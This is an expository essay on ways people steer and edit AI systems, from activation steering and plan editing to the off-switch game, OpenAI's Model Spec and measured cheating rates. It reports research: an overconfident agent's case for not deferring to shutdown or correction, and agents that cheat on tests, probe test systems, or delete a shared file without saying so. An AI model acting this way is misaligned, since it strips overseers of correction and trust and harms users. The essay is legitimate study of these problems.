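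*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports something similar for individual steps. The researchers took steps the model seemed not to need and replaced each one with text of the same length from the reasoning for another problem. Over 1,733 cases, accuracy changed by −0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. The same replacement elsewhere in the reasoning lowered accuracy. The exception was PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles whose steps depend closely on one another, where replacing the apparently unnecessary steps lowered accuracy by 8.8 percentage points.

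Some older results of this kind may show only that models copy the last line of the reasoning. Many tests use reasoning that ends with a line such as "The answer is 12". *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave models correct working followed by a wrong final line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line between 63% and 100% of the time. A 14-billion-parameter model did so 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter model about 1% of the time. With a small model, a user who corrects the working but leaves the last line unchanged may see no change in the answer, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had never used the working.

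The seemingly reassuring result for the largest model could mean that it followed the correct working or that it solved the problem again by itself. In the second case, it might also override a user's edits. More generally, a model that reliably recovers from inserted mistakes has learned not to rely on its own written steps, and it can't always distinguish a mistake from an edit that a person intended.

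These experiments also damage good reasoning and count how often the answer becomes wrong, which is an easier test than changing the reasoning to get a particular new answer, as a user wants to do. Using mathematics problems may also make written reasoning seem less useful as a control than it is, since a competition problem has one right answer and the model can often find it without help. If the theatre manager changes "assume a budget of £2,000" to "assume a budget of £500", the model can't work out the right budget by itself, so it should be more likely to use her figure. Putting the new budget in her request would work better still, since that is where the model normally gets its instructions.

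### Activation steering

Activation steering skips the readable representation and changes the model's internal states, or *activations*, directly. To make a model more formal, a researcher can collect pairs of formal and informal texts, record the activations for each, and average the differences. The result is a *steering vector* $v$. While the model writes, software adds it to the activations $h$ at some layer:

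$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The strength $\alpha$ works like a slider. Raising it should make the text more formal, and a negative value should make it less formal. Without retraining the model, the user can set a degree of formality that would be hard to describe in words.

Steering vectors don't always work. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues that the same vector can work on some inputs but have little or even the opposite effect on others. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), reliability also varies with the concept, the wording of the prompt, the data and the layer. Researchers can predict some of this variation. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), vectors worked better when the differences between the paired examples all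 pointed in roughly the same direction. If formal and informal texts differ in many unrelated ways, the average of those differences describes none of them well.

Steering can also cause side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares steering methods, including prompting, on two models. It measures how well each method produces the intended change and how much it harms the model's language quality, abilities, safety and reliability. No activation method achieved a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects, and made the text less fluent and less relevant to the instruction. The ranking depends partly on how the researchers combined the different harms into one score. Even so, a user who can get the change she wants by prompting has little reason to use the slider.

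### Which conditions each method meets

The table covers typical versions of each method.

| Method | Dependence | Completeness | Shared meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottleneck with second stage trained on true concepts | Yes | Only if the concept list is complete | Mostly |
| Bottleneck with both stages trained together | Yes | Hidden information often fills the gaps in the list | Not where values leak |
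| Bottleneck with extra unlabelled values | No | No, the user can't read the extra values | Good after suitable training |
| Generator with concepts | No | No | Varies, and the readout can mislead |
| Written reasoning | No, though early steps can matter a lot | No | Partly |
| Activation steering | No | No, each vector covers one property | Unreliable |

Only a bottleneck that relies solely on a complete list of concepts comes close to meeting all three. Such a list is realistic for a narrow task like grading a knee X-ray, where the profession has already agreed which signs count. Even then, if a radiologist corrects one sign but leaves a related one wrong, the model may handle the combination badly, so she should check the new grade as well as the sign she changed.

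## Editing programs and plans before they run

A program is an unusually good thing to edit, because the machine runs exactly what is written. Suppose an AI system writes the theatre's booking software, and the manager finds this line in it:

`price = full_price / 2 if age < 16 else full_price`

If the manager changes the age limit in the program from 16 to 18, every 17-year-old pays half price from the next sale on. A language model can ignore a correction to its written reasoning and answer from the original question, but the computer running this program has only the edited program to follow. The manager may never have mentioned an age limit, but the AI had to pick one to write a working program, and she can see which one it picked.

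A program meets the dependence condition for effective editing almost perfectly and the completeness condition fairly well. Some choices can still be made outside the text, for example by a library that rounds prices or a language model that judges whether a customer "seems eligible". The third condition, shared meaning, is harder to meet because the manager has to find the right line among hundreds, know that `<` excludes 16-year-olds, and notice that nothing covers a customer who gives no age. The machine also runs her mistakes as written, so if she types 81 instead of 18, nearly the whole audience pays half price.

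### A shared language of edits

Some systems spare users most of this reading by letting them change a program through menus and sliders. Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, extended one called cartokit, which writes a JavaScript program for an interactive map while the user adjusts the map on screen. Each use of a control produces a small structured edit, such as setting the fill colour of a layer. The set of possible edits is an *edit language*. A program $e$ is then whatever results from applying a series of edits, $\delta_1$ to $\delta_n$, to a starting program $e_0$:

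$$e = (\delta_n \circ \cdots \circ \delta_1)\, e_0$$

Ziegler and colleagues let GPT-5 write in the same language. If a user asks for the Democratic vote share by precinct in political colours, the model returns four edits that turn the layer into a map shading each area by value, pick the data column to show, set how to group the values, and choose a red-and-blue colour scheme. cartokit applies these edits as if the user had clicked the controls herself, so the menus change to match and she can undo the edits one at a time.

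Cartokit uses constrained decoding, a hard control over the form of the model's output, so the model can return only legal edits. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token is added, software checks whether the resulting text could still become a legal edit, and rules the token out if not. A colour has to be a # followed by six hexadecimal digits, so the model can't put a G after the #. It also can't name a column that the data doesn't contain.

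It doesn't ensure that an edit does what the user meant. One participant in the study asked for a map shaded by `pct_dem_lead`, the Democratic lead in per cent, but GPT-5 used `votes_total`, the number of votes. The edit was legal because both columns exist. The map looked plausible, and the participant didn't notice the error, despite having 15 years of JavaScript experience and being able to check the program, the menus and the map.

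The shared edit language also helps with steering because the user can always go back to the menus and sliders. If the model could rewrite the program freely, it might add code that no menu or slider corresponds to, and the controls would gradually stop working.

### When people point and when they prompt

Ziegler and colleagues tested the combined system on 18 people, two thirds of them data journalists. Half were experienced JavaScript programmers and half near-novices. In this *within-subjects* design, every participant used all three tools: cartokit with prompts added, ordinary cartokit, and GitHub Copilot's web chat running GPT-5. With each tool, they had 30 minutes to reproduce a map from *The Washington Post*, then ten minutes to make any map they liked. The researchers varied the order of the tools and the map paired with each, so that practice wouldn't favour any one tool.

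| Reproducing a map | Controls and prompts | Controls only | Prompts only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Median time | 7 min 11 s | 5 min 17 s | Over 30 min |
| Reported workload (0 to 20) | 4.86 | 4.33 | 10.02 |

Adding prompts to the controls didn't measurably help. The combined system was somewhat slower, though the difference could be due to chance. When participants had both, they made 2,946 edits, of which 181 (6.14%) came from natural language. Those 181 edits came from 55 prompts, so prompting made up roughly 2% of participants' actions.

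Most of the time, participants already knew which control to use, and one said that describing the change "didn't feel faster". The menus also showed them what they could do next, so they only had to recognise an option, which is the advantage Shneiderman expects from his control panels. People who had used cartokit first often wrote better-organised prompts for Copilot, listing the map type, data column and colour scheme in the same order as cartokit's menus.

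Participants prompted mainly to avoid tedious work. Setting the boundaries between colours by hand took six to nine entries, so one participant asked the model to set them at every ten percentage points. Others styled one layer by hand and had the model copy the style to another. One copy missed three settings, which the participant spotted on the map and fixed with the controls. A few people prompted because they were stuck or wanted an analysis that cartokit had no controls for.

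Ten of the 18 participants gave up on the model after errors or timeouts, some after just one. The 6.14% therefore partly reflects how slow and unreliable GPT-5 was in this system, and a better model would probably raise it. The participants were also more used to direct manipulation. All 18 had used it in mapping or drawing software, but only 11 had ever used a language model for programming.

The comparison with Copilot is more out of date. cartokit has controls for exactly the kind of map the participants had to make, while Copilot had to write a whole program, and its programs often displayed nothing. In July 2026, Ziegler and colleagues gave the same tasks to Claude Code, a coding agent, running Opus 4.8. It completed two of the three maps from the written instructions alone. On the third, it styled one layer wrongly and transformed the data in another incorrectly, and it needed two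 further prompts to finish. A 50% completion rate therefore no longer describes what prompting can do, but the third map still depended on a researcher who knew the data well enough to see the problems.

I'd be careful about generalising any of this beyond map-making.

### One cycle of planning and revising

Most people can't read JavaScript, and most errands don't fit a fixed set of edits, so many agents show the user a plan in ordinary language. For Microsoft's open-source agent *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) considered writing plans as Python programs, which can express much more, but chose a list of plain sentences because users can read and edit it. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts a similar plan inside a document editor for researchers. The idea comes from computational notebooks, where a programmer runs code one piece at a time and looks at each result.

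Suppose the theatre manager needs a train and a hotel for a visiting director. Cocoa only works with research papers, but its controls would suit this task too. One cycle would go like this:

1. *Propose.* Magentic-UI asks a question if the request is unclear, then lists its steps: find a train, choose a suitable hotel, book both, email the director. Cocoa offers a few different plans to pick from.
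2. *Edit.* The manager adds "arriving before 6 pm" to the first step. In Cocoa she can also assign a step to herself, and if an edit makes the later steps pointless, Cocoa suggests new ones.
3. *Run.* Magentic-UI starts once she accepts the plan. Cocoa lets her run the whole plan or one step at a time.
4. *Pause.* She can interrupt Magentic-UI at any point and take over its browser. It also asks for approval before actions that its developers marked as irreversible, such as uploading a file, and a second language model judges doubtful cases such as clicking a button. Cocoa stops when it reaches a step she has kept for herself.
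5. *Revise.* If the trains are full, Magentic-UI draws up a new plan for her to approve. In Cocoa she can correct the result of one step and rerun everything after it.

Magentic-UI did not let users go back to a finished step and rerun from there, and four of the 12 people who tried it asked for this feature.

### Whether editing a plan improves the result

Feng and colleagues had 16 researchers work on open questions from their own projects, once with Cocoa and once with a chat interface to the same underlying agent. The researchers rated how easily they could steer each system on a scale from 1 to 5. The median was 4 for Cocoa and 3 for the chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower than the chat. With Cocoa, they spent 15.2% of the session refining the agent's results or doing steps themselves, compared with 3.1% on the nearest equivalent in the chat.

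Participants gave the results from Cocoa and the chat the same median utility rating, 3.5. Ease of use didn't differ significantly, but with 16 people that is weak evidence that the extra controls didn't make Cocoa harder to use. The chat had no editable plan, so the study can't show which of Cocoa's features made people feel more in control.

Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed (32.6%) and reassigned 15. In the lab they gave nearly everything to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly for lack of time. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on their own research, they kept more steps for themselves, such as deciding what was new about a project or reading key papers closely. How much people delegate in a 90-minute session may be a poor guide to how much they delegate in their own work.

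Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI with a simulated user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files. Magentic-UI got 30.3% right by itself and 51.9% right with help from a language model that played the user and had a human-written solution plan for each question. The simulated user commented on the agent's plan, helped when asked, and supplied the final answer itself in 18% of the tasks. So the gain comes from adding a knowledgeable helper, and it's unclear how much came from better plans.

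The 12 real users often edited plans to add personal preferences, which no benchmark answer could have contained. Several found editing easy, but five complained about wordy plans that packed several ideas into one step, and some changes users made during a run had no effect.

The most direct test of plan editing is less encouraging. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, with an agent running GPT-3.5-turbo. Depending on their group, participants could edit the agent's plan before it ran, check and correct each action as it ran, do both, or do neither. Three of the initial plans were good and three had flaws.

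Editing helped with one flawed plan, which put two currency trades into a single step. The agent carried out only one action per step, so it always skipped one of the trades. Editing raised the share of users who got the right result from zero to between 10% and 13%. But it made all three good plans worse on average. In the simplest task, setting an alarm, the agent working alone succeeded 95% of the time with its own plan and 75% of the time with plans that users had been able to edit.

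He and colleagues also expected that working on a plan would make people better at judging it. They counted trust as *calibrated* if a participant trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. About half of the judgements were calibrated, whether or not people could edit. Between 79% and 97% of the participants who couldn't edit trusted each flawed plan. He and colleagues think the plans looked too plausible, because they were neatly structured and covered most of what the task required.

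Some of this is specific to the experiment. The agent was weak by current standards, and participants had to remember a technical rule about one action per step to spot the error in the currency plan. They were also editing plans for somebody else's errands, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan. The experiment didn't measure edits that add a user's own preferences, such as that she hates early trains. Still, it's decent evidence that people are bad at spotting errors in plausible plans, and that letting them edit the plans doesn't fix this.

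### The choice inside "choose a suitable hotel"

The manager read and approved all four steps of her plan for the visiting director. The second was "choose a suitable hotel". The agent followed the plan exactly and booked the cheapest room within a mile of the theatre, which was non-refundable and above a nightclub. But "suitable" could have meant quiet, refundable, close to the station or wheelchair-accessible, and the manager never chose between these. By approving the step she left that choice to the agent, and she could not tell from the plan how the agent would make it.

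Something similar happened to one of Magentic-UI's users, who asked how much an aquarium pass would save a family. The agent assumed the user didn't live in Washington State. The request didn't say this, and it affected the price.

The sixth task in the experiment by He and colleagues shows that a good plan doesn't guarantee a good result. Participants had to arrange a week in Japan that included certain sights, a visit to Nara on 4 October, and hotels for no more than 10,000 yen a night. The plan was correct and earned full marks for quality. But one of its steps was to select an itinerary from several suggestions, and the agent usually picked one that didn't match the request. When the agent ran without supervision, 3% to 6% of the trips were correct. Letting users check each action raised the share to 22% or 23%, so most people who could correct the itinerary still ended up with a wrong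 one.

In that case, the requirements were even written down. Well over half of the people who left both planning and execution to the agent trusted a wrong result.

A program needs a rule for choosing a "suitable" hotel, such as the lowest price among those rated above 8, unless it passes the decision to a language model. The rule may be bad, but the manager can find it and change it. With a plan in ordinary language, she has to notice that a rule is missing. She can then write her criteria into the step, or split it in two so that the agent finds five hotels and she picks one. Cocoa lets her do this by assigning the second step to herself. Neither remedy works for a choice she hasn't thought of, and she can't split every step without doing most of the work herself.

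*DoubleAgents*, by Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), is meant to show the user such choices as they come up. It organises seminars by email. The user first approves a plan, such as asking four speakers when they are free, then a list of actions, and then the text of each email, which shows her the tone and wording that the plan left open. If a speaker asks to appear by Zoom and no rule covers this, the agent stops and asks her. Her answer becomes a rule for later cases.

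This depends on the agent recognising when a case is new. In a test with 100 messages, it classified 93% correctly when it could see the existing rules and some examples. A wrong classification could lead the agent to interrupt needlessly or to handle a new situation without asking.

Ten people used DoubleAgents in two sessions on consecutive days to schedule four simulated speakers. Their average self-rated reliance on it rose from 4.90 to 5.75 out of 7. Their comfort with letting it draft emails rose to nearly 6.8, but their comfort with letting it send emails without review reached only about 4.3. Comfort with unreviewed sending didn't change significantly for emails asking a speaker to clarify something. One participant explained that such emails usually fall outside the plan and the rules.

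Two organisers then used it for three real events, over four to 12 days, with 27 invitations in all. They kept approval over every action. Both found it helpful, though one had to return to the simulation to refine the rules because real speakers did things that the simulated ones hadn't. These results are about how people felt, and Long and colleagues had no comparison group. They also didn't check whether the extra reliance was justified, which matters because participants in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment also trusted their agent, often wrongly.

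### An interface both can read

De Masi (2026), in *Terminal Is All You Need*, argues that people and agents need an interface that both can read and operate. De Masi's example is the terminal, a text window in which programmers type commands. Coding agents from competing companies have settled on a similar exchange of text, and De Masi gives three reasons for its success. Language models already produce text, so they can issue commands without first interpreting a screen. The user can read each action and the agent's explanation of it in the same place. She can also ask for what she wants in ordinary language, so she no longer has to remember commands.

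In one of De Masi's examples, an agent plans to check email formats and password strength on a web form. The user tells it to drop the password check and check that usernames are unique. The agent shows a revised plan and waits for approval. De Masi recommends the same kind of editable plan for agents that work through graphical interfaces, where a user may see the pointer move without knowing what the agent is trying to do.

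The argument draws on existing tools and theory and includes no experiment. Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation, which is that programmers work on text files and are used to terminals. De Masi concedes that visual and spatial tasks will need more than text. Some of the supporting evidence is out of date, such as a 2024 benchmark on which the best agent completed 12% of tasks on a graphical desktop, compared with 72% for people. If agents can operate ordinary screens well, they have less need for a special interface, but users still need to understand what the agents are doing.

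cartokit suggests that the user and the model can share the same edits without reading them in the same form. GPT-5 wrote each edit as text, and the user saw it as a change in a menu. One participant asked for data grouped "by increments of 0.25" and could tell from the menu that the model had switched to equal intervals, which wasn't quite the request. The map alone would have made that hard to see, and so would the JavaScript.

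Copilot presented everything as text, and over half of the participants complained about the amount. One said, "Not convinced by this," after watching more than 600 lines appear.

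## How a delegated agent can be kept to its user's goals

Someone who doesn't want to read 600 lines of code, or approve every step of a hotel booking, needs an agent that makes good choices by itself. Maes argued that people delegate because their attention is limited. A better reason to delegate is that a good delegate fills in what the user left out. A competent human assistant asked to book the director a hotel avoids a room above a nightclub without being told to.

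### Why a stated goal leaves gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares giving an AI agent a goal with hiring a person. In economics, a *complete contingent contract* fixes the worker's reward for every action in every situation, so that following the contract always serves the employer. In practice, hardly anyone can write one. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

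An AI agent's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour in training, has the same kind of gaps. OpenAI once trained an agent on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The agent learned to score highly by circling the targets that gave points, and it never finished the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such errors in reward design "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Designers can't think of every circumstance, and covering the ones they do think of takes time. They also don't know how to turn some things people value into a score that a system can learn from. Sometimes designers sensibly leave a gap because they expect to know more later and plan to revise the reward then.

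Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply implied terms. The theatre manager doesn't have to tell a human designer not to print "last few seats" for a half-empty house. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI that can fill gaps in the same way. This was a distant goal in 2018, but language models have since learned a great deal about law and custom from text. A current agent could probably explain why the line is misleading, but it might still print it if its goal is to sell tickets.

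Unlike an employee, who arrives with their own interests, an AI agent gets its goal from its designers. Conflict can still arise when the reward differs from what people want, because the agent can then do well on the reward at their expense.

### The steering problem

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed a similar question about capable systems in Arbital's *The steering problem*. "Steering" here means directing an AI's abilities towards something useful, not guiding its work in detail. Suppose developers have black boxes that predict, learn and answer questions as well as a particular person, Hugh. Can they use those boxes to write a program as useful as Hugh would be if he sincerely wanted to help?

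The program passes Christiano's test if any project that relies on Hugh could use the program instead, without much more time, money or human labour and without significant extra side effects. This is a high standard, because the program fails if the manager has to double-check its bookings but wouldn't double-check Hugh's.

Christiano's example is an AI that has to run an academic conference. The organisers could try to specify what makes a conference good, but the list would never be complete. They could have the AI imitate successful organisers, but then it could never do better than they do. Or they could tell it to maximise the participants' satisfaction, but they would have to measure that. A thorough evaluation takes a lot of effort, and if the evaluation is superficial, the AI will plan the conference to score well on it rather than to satisfy the participants.

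One way to avoid the problem is to let people make the decisions and use AI only as a tool. Christiano considers this appropriate while AI systems are limited, but not once a million people would have to oversee a billion machines, or engineers would have to handle each Google search as it comes in. Supervisors may also fail to understand the work, as a physics undergraduate might if put in charge of a team of world-class physicists. These examples show that people can't make every decision, though they may still be able to make the consequential ones. Someone has to identify those, and in a long task that will often be the agent.

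### When to act, ask or wait

An agent can ask when it isn't sure what its user wants, but asking about everything saves her no work. In 1999 Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who proposed combining automated services with direct manipulation, gave a rule for deciding when to ask. His program LookOut read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that she wanted to arrange a meeting. Depending on that estimate, it opened her calendar with the details filled in, asked whether she wanted help, or did nothing.

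Let $p$ be the probability that she wants the meeting. If she does, acting is better than waiting by an amount $B$. If she doesn't, acting is worse than waiting by $C$. The agent should act rather than wait when $pB > (1-p)C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

The threshold is 0.5 if a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, and 0.9 if it does nine times as much harm.

Asking adds a third option. It gains less than acting when she wants the meeting, because she has to answer a question first, but it costs only a small interruption when she doesn't. Suppose the director writes, "Could we talk on Thursday?", and the values are as follows:

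| | She wants the meeting | She doesn't | Expected value | At $p = 0.6$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act | 10 | −10 | $20p - 10$ | 2 |
| Ask | 7 | −1 | $8p - 1$ | 3.8 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent should wait while $p$ is below 0.125, ask between 0.125 and 0.75, and act above 0.75. If acting means sending an invitation that she can't take back, and the penalty for a mistaken one is 50 instead of 10, the upper threshold rises to about 0.94. This explains why the students complained when their agent emailed a professor without asking. The agent may well have been right that they wanted the email sent, but sending it was irreversible, and answering a question would have taken them little effort.

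The rule depends on the 10 and the −50 being accurate, and someone has to supply them. With the wrong values, the agent will interrupt her unnecessarily or fail to ask when it should. The rule also assumes that her answer is correct, which matters more once the agent's judgement might be better than hers.

### Uncertainty as a reason to accept correction

An *assistance game*, known technically as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine share the aim of getting the person what she wants. Only she knows what that is, so the machine has to learn it from what she says and does.

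Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used an assistance game to find out when a machine has reason to let a person switch it off. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to resist even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself, because, as Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Their game has one decision for each player:

1. The agent acts at once, switches itself off, or tells the person what it would like to do and waits.
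2. If it waits, the person lets it go ahead or switches it off.
3. The action has some value to her if it happens, and switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the theatre's agent has designed a poster and could order two hundred copies. It estimates a 0.6 probability that the order is worth +10 to the manager and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. Ordering at once has an expected value of $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent shows her the poster first and she always judges correctly, she approves the order if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so the expected value is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$.

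In this example the agent gains 4 by deferring, even though obedience is not one of its goals and it thinks the poster is probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. Deferring helps because the agent learns about what the person wants from her decision.

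Real people make mistakes. Suppose the manager makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whichever kind of poster it is. She then approves a good order with probability $1-e$ and a bad one with probability $e$, which gives

$$0.6(1-e) \times 10 - 0.4e \times 10 = 6 - 10e$$

Deferring is better than ordering at once only if $6 - 10e > 2$, or $e < 0.4$. If the agent's confidence that the order is good is $q$ instead of 0.6, with the same gain and loss, the condition becomes $e < 1 - q$. The agent should therefore defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is, so an agent that is 99% sure has no reason to defer to someone who errs 2% of the time.

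Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also solve the case where the action could have any value and the agent's belief is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that she allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'$ its slope, and $\Pr(C)$ the probability that she overrules the agent's best guess. The agent's gain from deferring is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

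The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how closely the user's decisions track the real value. The second term is the loss the agent would expect if the user pressed the switch at random. If the user's decisions are no better than random, the first term is zero and only the expected loss remains.

### Assumptions behind the result

The model assumes that the person knows, at least roughly, how good the action is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this explicit by letting chance pick the action's value and revealing it to the human but not the robot. This assumption is reasonable when the manager is reviewing a poster, but much less so when she is reviewing a database design.

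Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that imperfect people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, and so mostly err on things that hardly matter. But high-stakes decisions are often complicated, which may make people more likely to get them wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people shouldn't have the off switch, such as a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car.

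Unlike Horvitz's rule, the game leaves out the value of the person's attention. If checking the poster takes up 3 units of the manager's time, deferring is worth $3 - 10e$, which is better than ordering at once only if she is wrong less than 10% of the time. An agent that proposes dozens of actions an hour would therefore have to stop deferring on many of them, even to a fairly reliable manager.

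The game also ends after one decision, and the agent can learn what the person wants only from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with other sources might disable its off switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. A theatre agent that can read years of the manager's email has such a source.

### An agent with the wrong model of its user

A more serious objection is that the agent compares the options using its own estimates, and if these are wrong, it may stop deferring when correction would help. Suppose the poster's real chance of being good is 0.6, but the agent estimates 0.99, and the manager errs 5% of the time. The agent calculates that ordering at once is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.4, so it orders. At the real chance of 0.6, ordering is worth 2 and deferring is worth 5.5.

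Her objection might not change its estimate enough, either. Suppose she sees the poster and says no. By Bayes' rule, an agent that started at 0.99 and knows she errs 5% of the time still puts the chance that the poster is good at

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.05}{0.99 \times 0.05 + 0.01 \times 0.95} \approx 0.84$$

It would conclude that she had probably made a mistake. An agent that started at the correct 0.6 would drop to about 0.07 and accept her decision.

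One reply is to make agents represent their uncertainty accurately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend this, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a version of the problem in which the person first communicates her preferences and the agent learns a model of them. When the person isn't fully rational, the agent will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. The advice is sound but hard to follow, because designers would need to know how wrong the agent's model might be in situations they haven't thought of, and failing to foresee situations is also what makes contracts incomplete.

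Designers could instead make agents more uncertain about their users' goals than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes them less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions an agent can choose from. For example, an agent that doesn't know what the manager wants can't pick a sensible poster to show her.

Another reply is to require deference directly, so that it doesn't depend on a calculation. Soares and colleagues earlier tried to do this mathematically, by adjusting an agent's goal so that the agent would allow a shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best outcome of that approach was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Companies now mostly try to require deference through written rules and training.

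### OpenAI's Model Spec

Current agents run on language models, which don't normally keep an explicit list of possible goals with a probability for each. Developers write a document describing how a model should behave and train the model to follow it. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

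OpenAI's revised Model Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. OpenAI treats instructions as usually, but not always, the clearest signal of what people value. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a new section on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

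*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the passage closest to the off-switch problem, which concerns how far a model should guess what a user wants. OpenAI rejects purely literal obedience because it fails in cases that users didn't anticipate. It also rejects a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she might regret it, but it shouldn't treat a decision it predicts she will make later as one she has already made.

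An agent in an assistance game would do best not to send the email if it were 95% sure that the manager would regret it and thought she misjudged such things more than 5% of the time. Under the Spec, the model instead warns her and leaves the decision to her. It should also support correction and shutdown in general. This answers the objection about wrong models better than the game does, because an overconfident agent still has to defer. However, the agent sometimes lets her make a mistake it could have prevented.

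Mowshowitz welcomes much of this but objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do when the values conflict. OpenAI also moved the principle about controlling and communicating side effects from a level that nobody can override to one that users can. Incomplete instructions tend to leave out side effects. But users have to override the principle explicitly, so it still applies when they say nothing about it, and Mowshowitz reports an AI model's assessment that the change makes no practical difference.

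A written rule works only as well as the model has been trained to follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow its new Model Spec and is exploring new training methods, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). The Spec is therefore a soft control, which guides a model's behavior without guaranteeing it, much as a pose map guides an image model.

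The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that keeping an agent to its user's goals is especially hard when the agent is powerful, because developers can't safely test whether it would refuse a chance to do something catastrophic. They have to infer that from its other behaviour, including how it acts in tests where misbehaviour does little harm. Flawed tests weaken the inference. If developers reward an agent for cheating they can't detect, they may be training it to cheat elsewhere.

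Carlsmith is more optimistic about the instructions themselves. Sabotage, harming people and escaping human control plainly violate almost any reasonable instructions, so nobody has to write a complete contract to rule them out. This is a good answer to part of the incompleteness problem because it covers the worst outcomes, but an agent could still make a misleading poster or book a bad hotel without violating its instructions.

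Developers can also test an agent far more thoroughly than an employer can test an employee. They can put the same model through thousands of situations, change one detail at a time, and see how each round of training affects its behaviour. Carlsmith thinks this could make AI behaviour easier to study than human behaviour. Such testing is probably the best reason to expect delegation to become more trustworthy.

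### How often agents cheat

Some of this testing is now public. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of *reward hacking*, where an agent cheats to pass the check on its work. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

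| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Encouragingly, cheating rates differ by a factor of almost 80 among models with broadly similar uses, so cheating isn't an unavoidable result of giving an agent a goal. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated much less than Opus 5. But the exact rates are uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so the order of the best models could easily change. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

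Even at a cheating rate of 0.8% per task, an agent that did 100 tasks like these would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once, if the runs were independent. The rate should be lower on tasks that offer fewer opportunities to cheat, but a user who delegates all day can't assume it is zero.

Stricter instructions can reduce cheating by a delegated agent, but they don't reliably prevent it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set included a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% of runs to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under a stricter prompt. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test system, as one would expect if an agent looks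 for whatever the rules make hardest to notice. These models date from July 2026 or earlier, and the best models have probably improved since.

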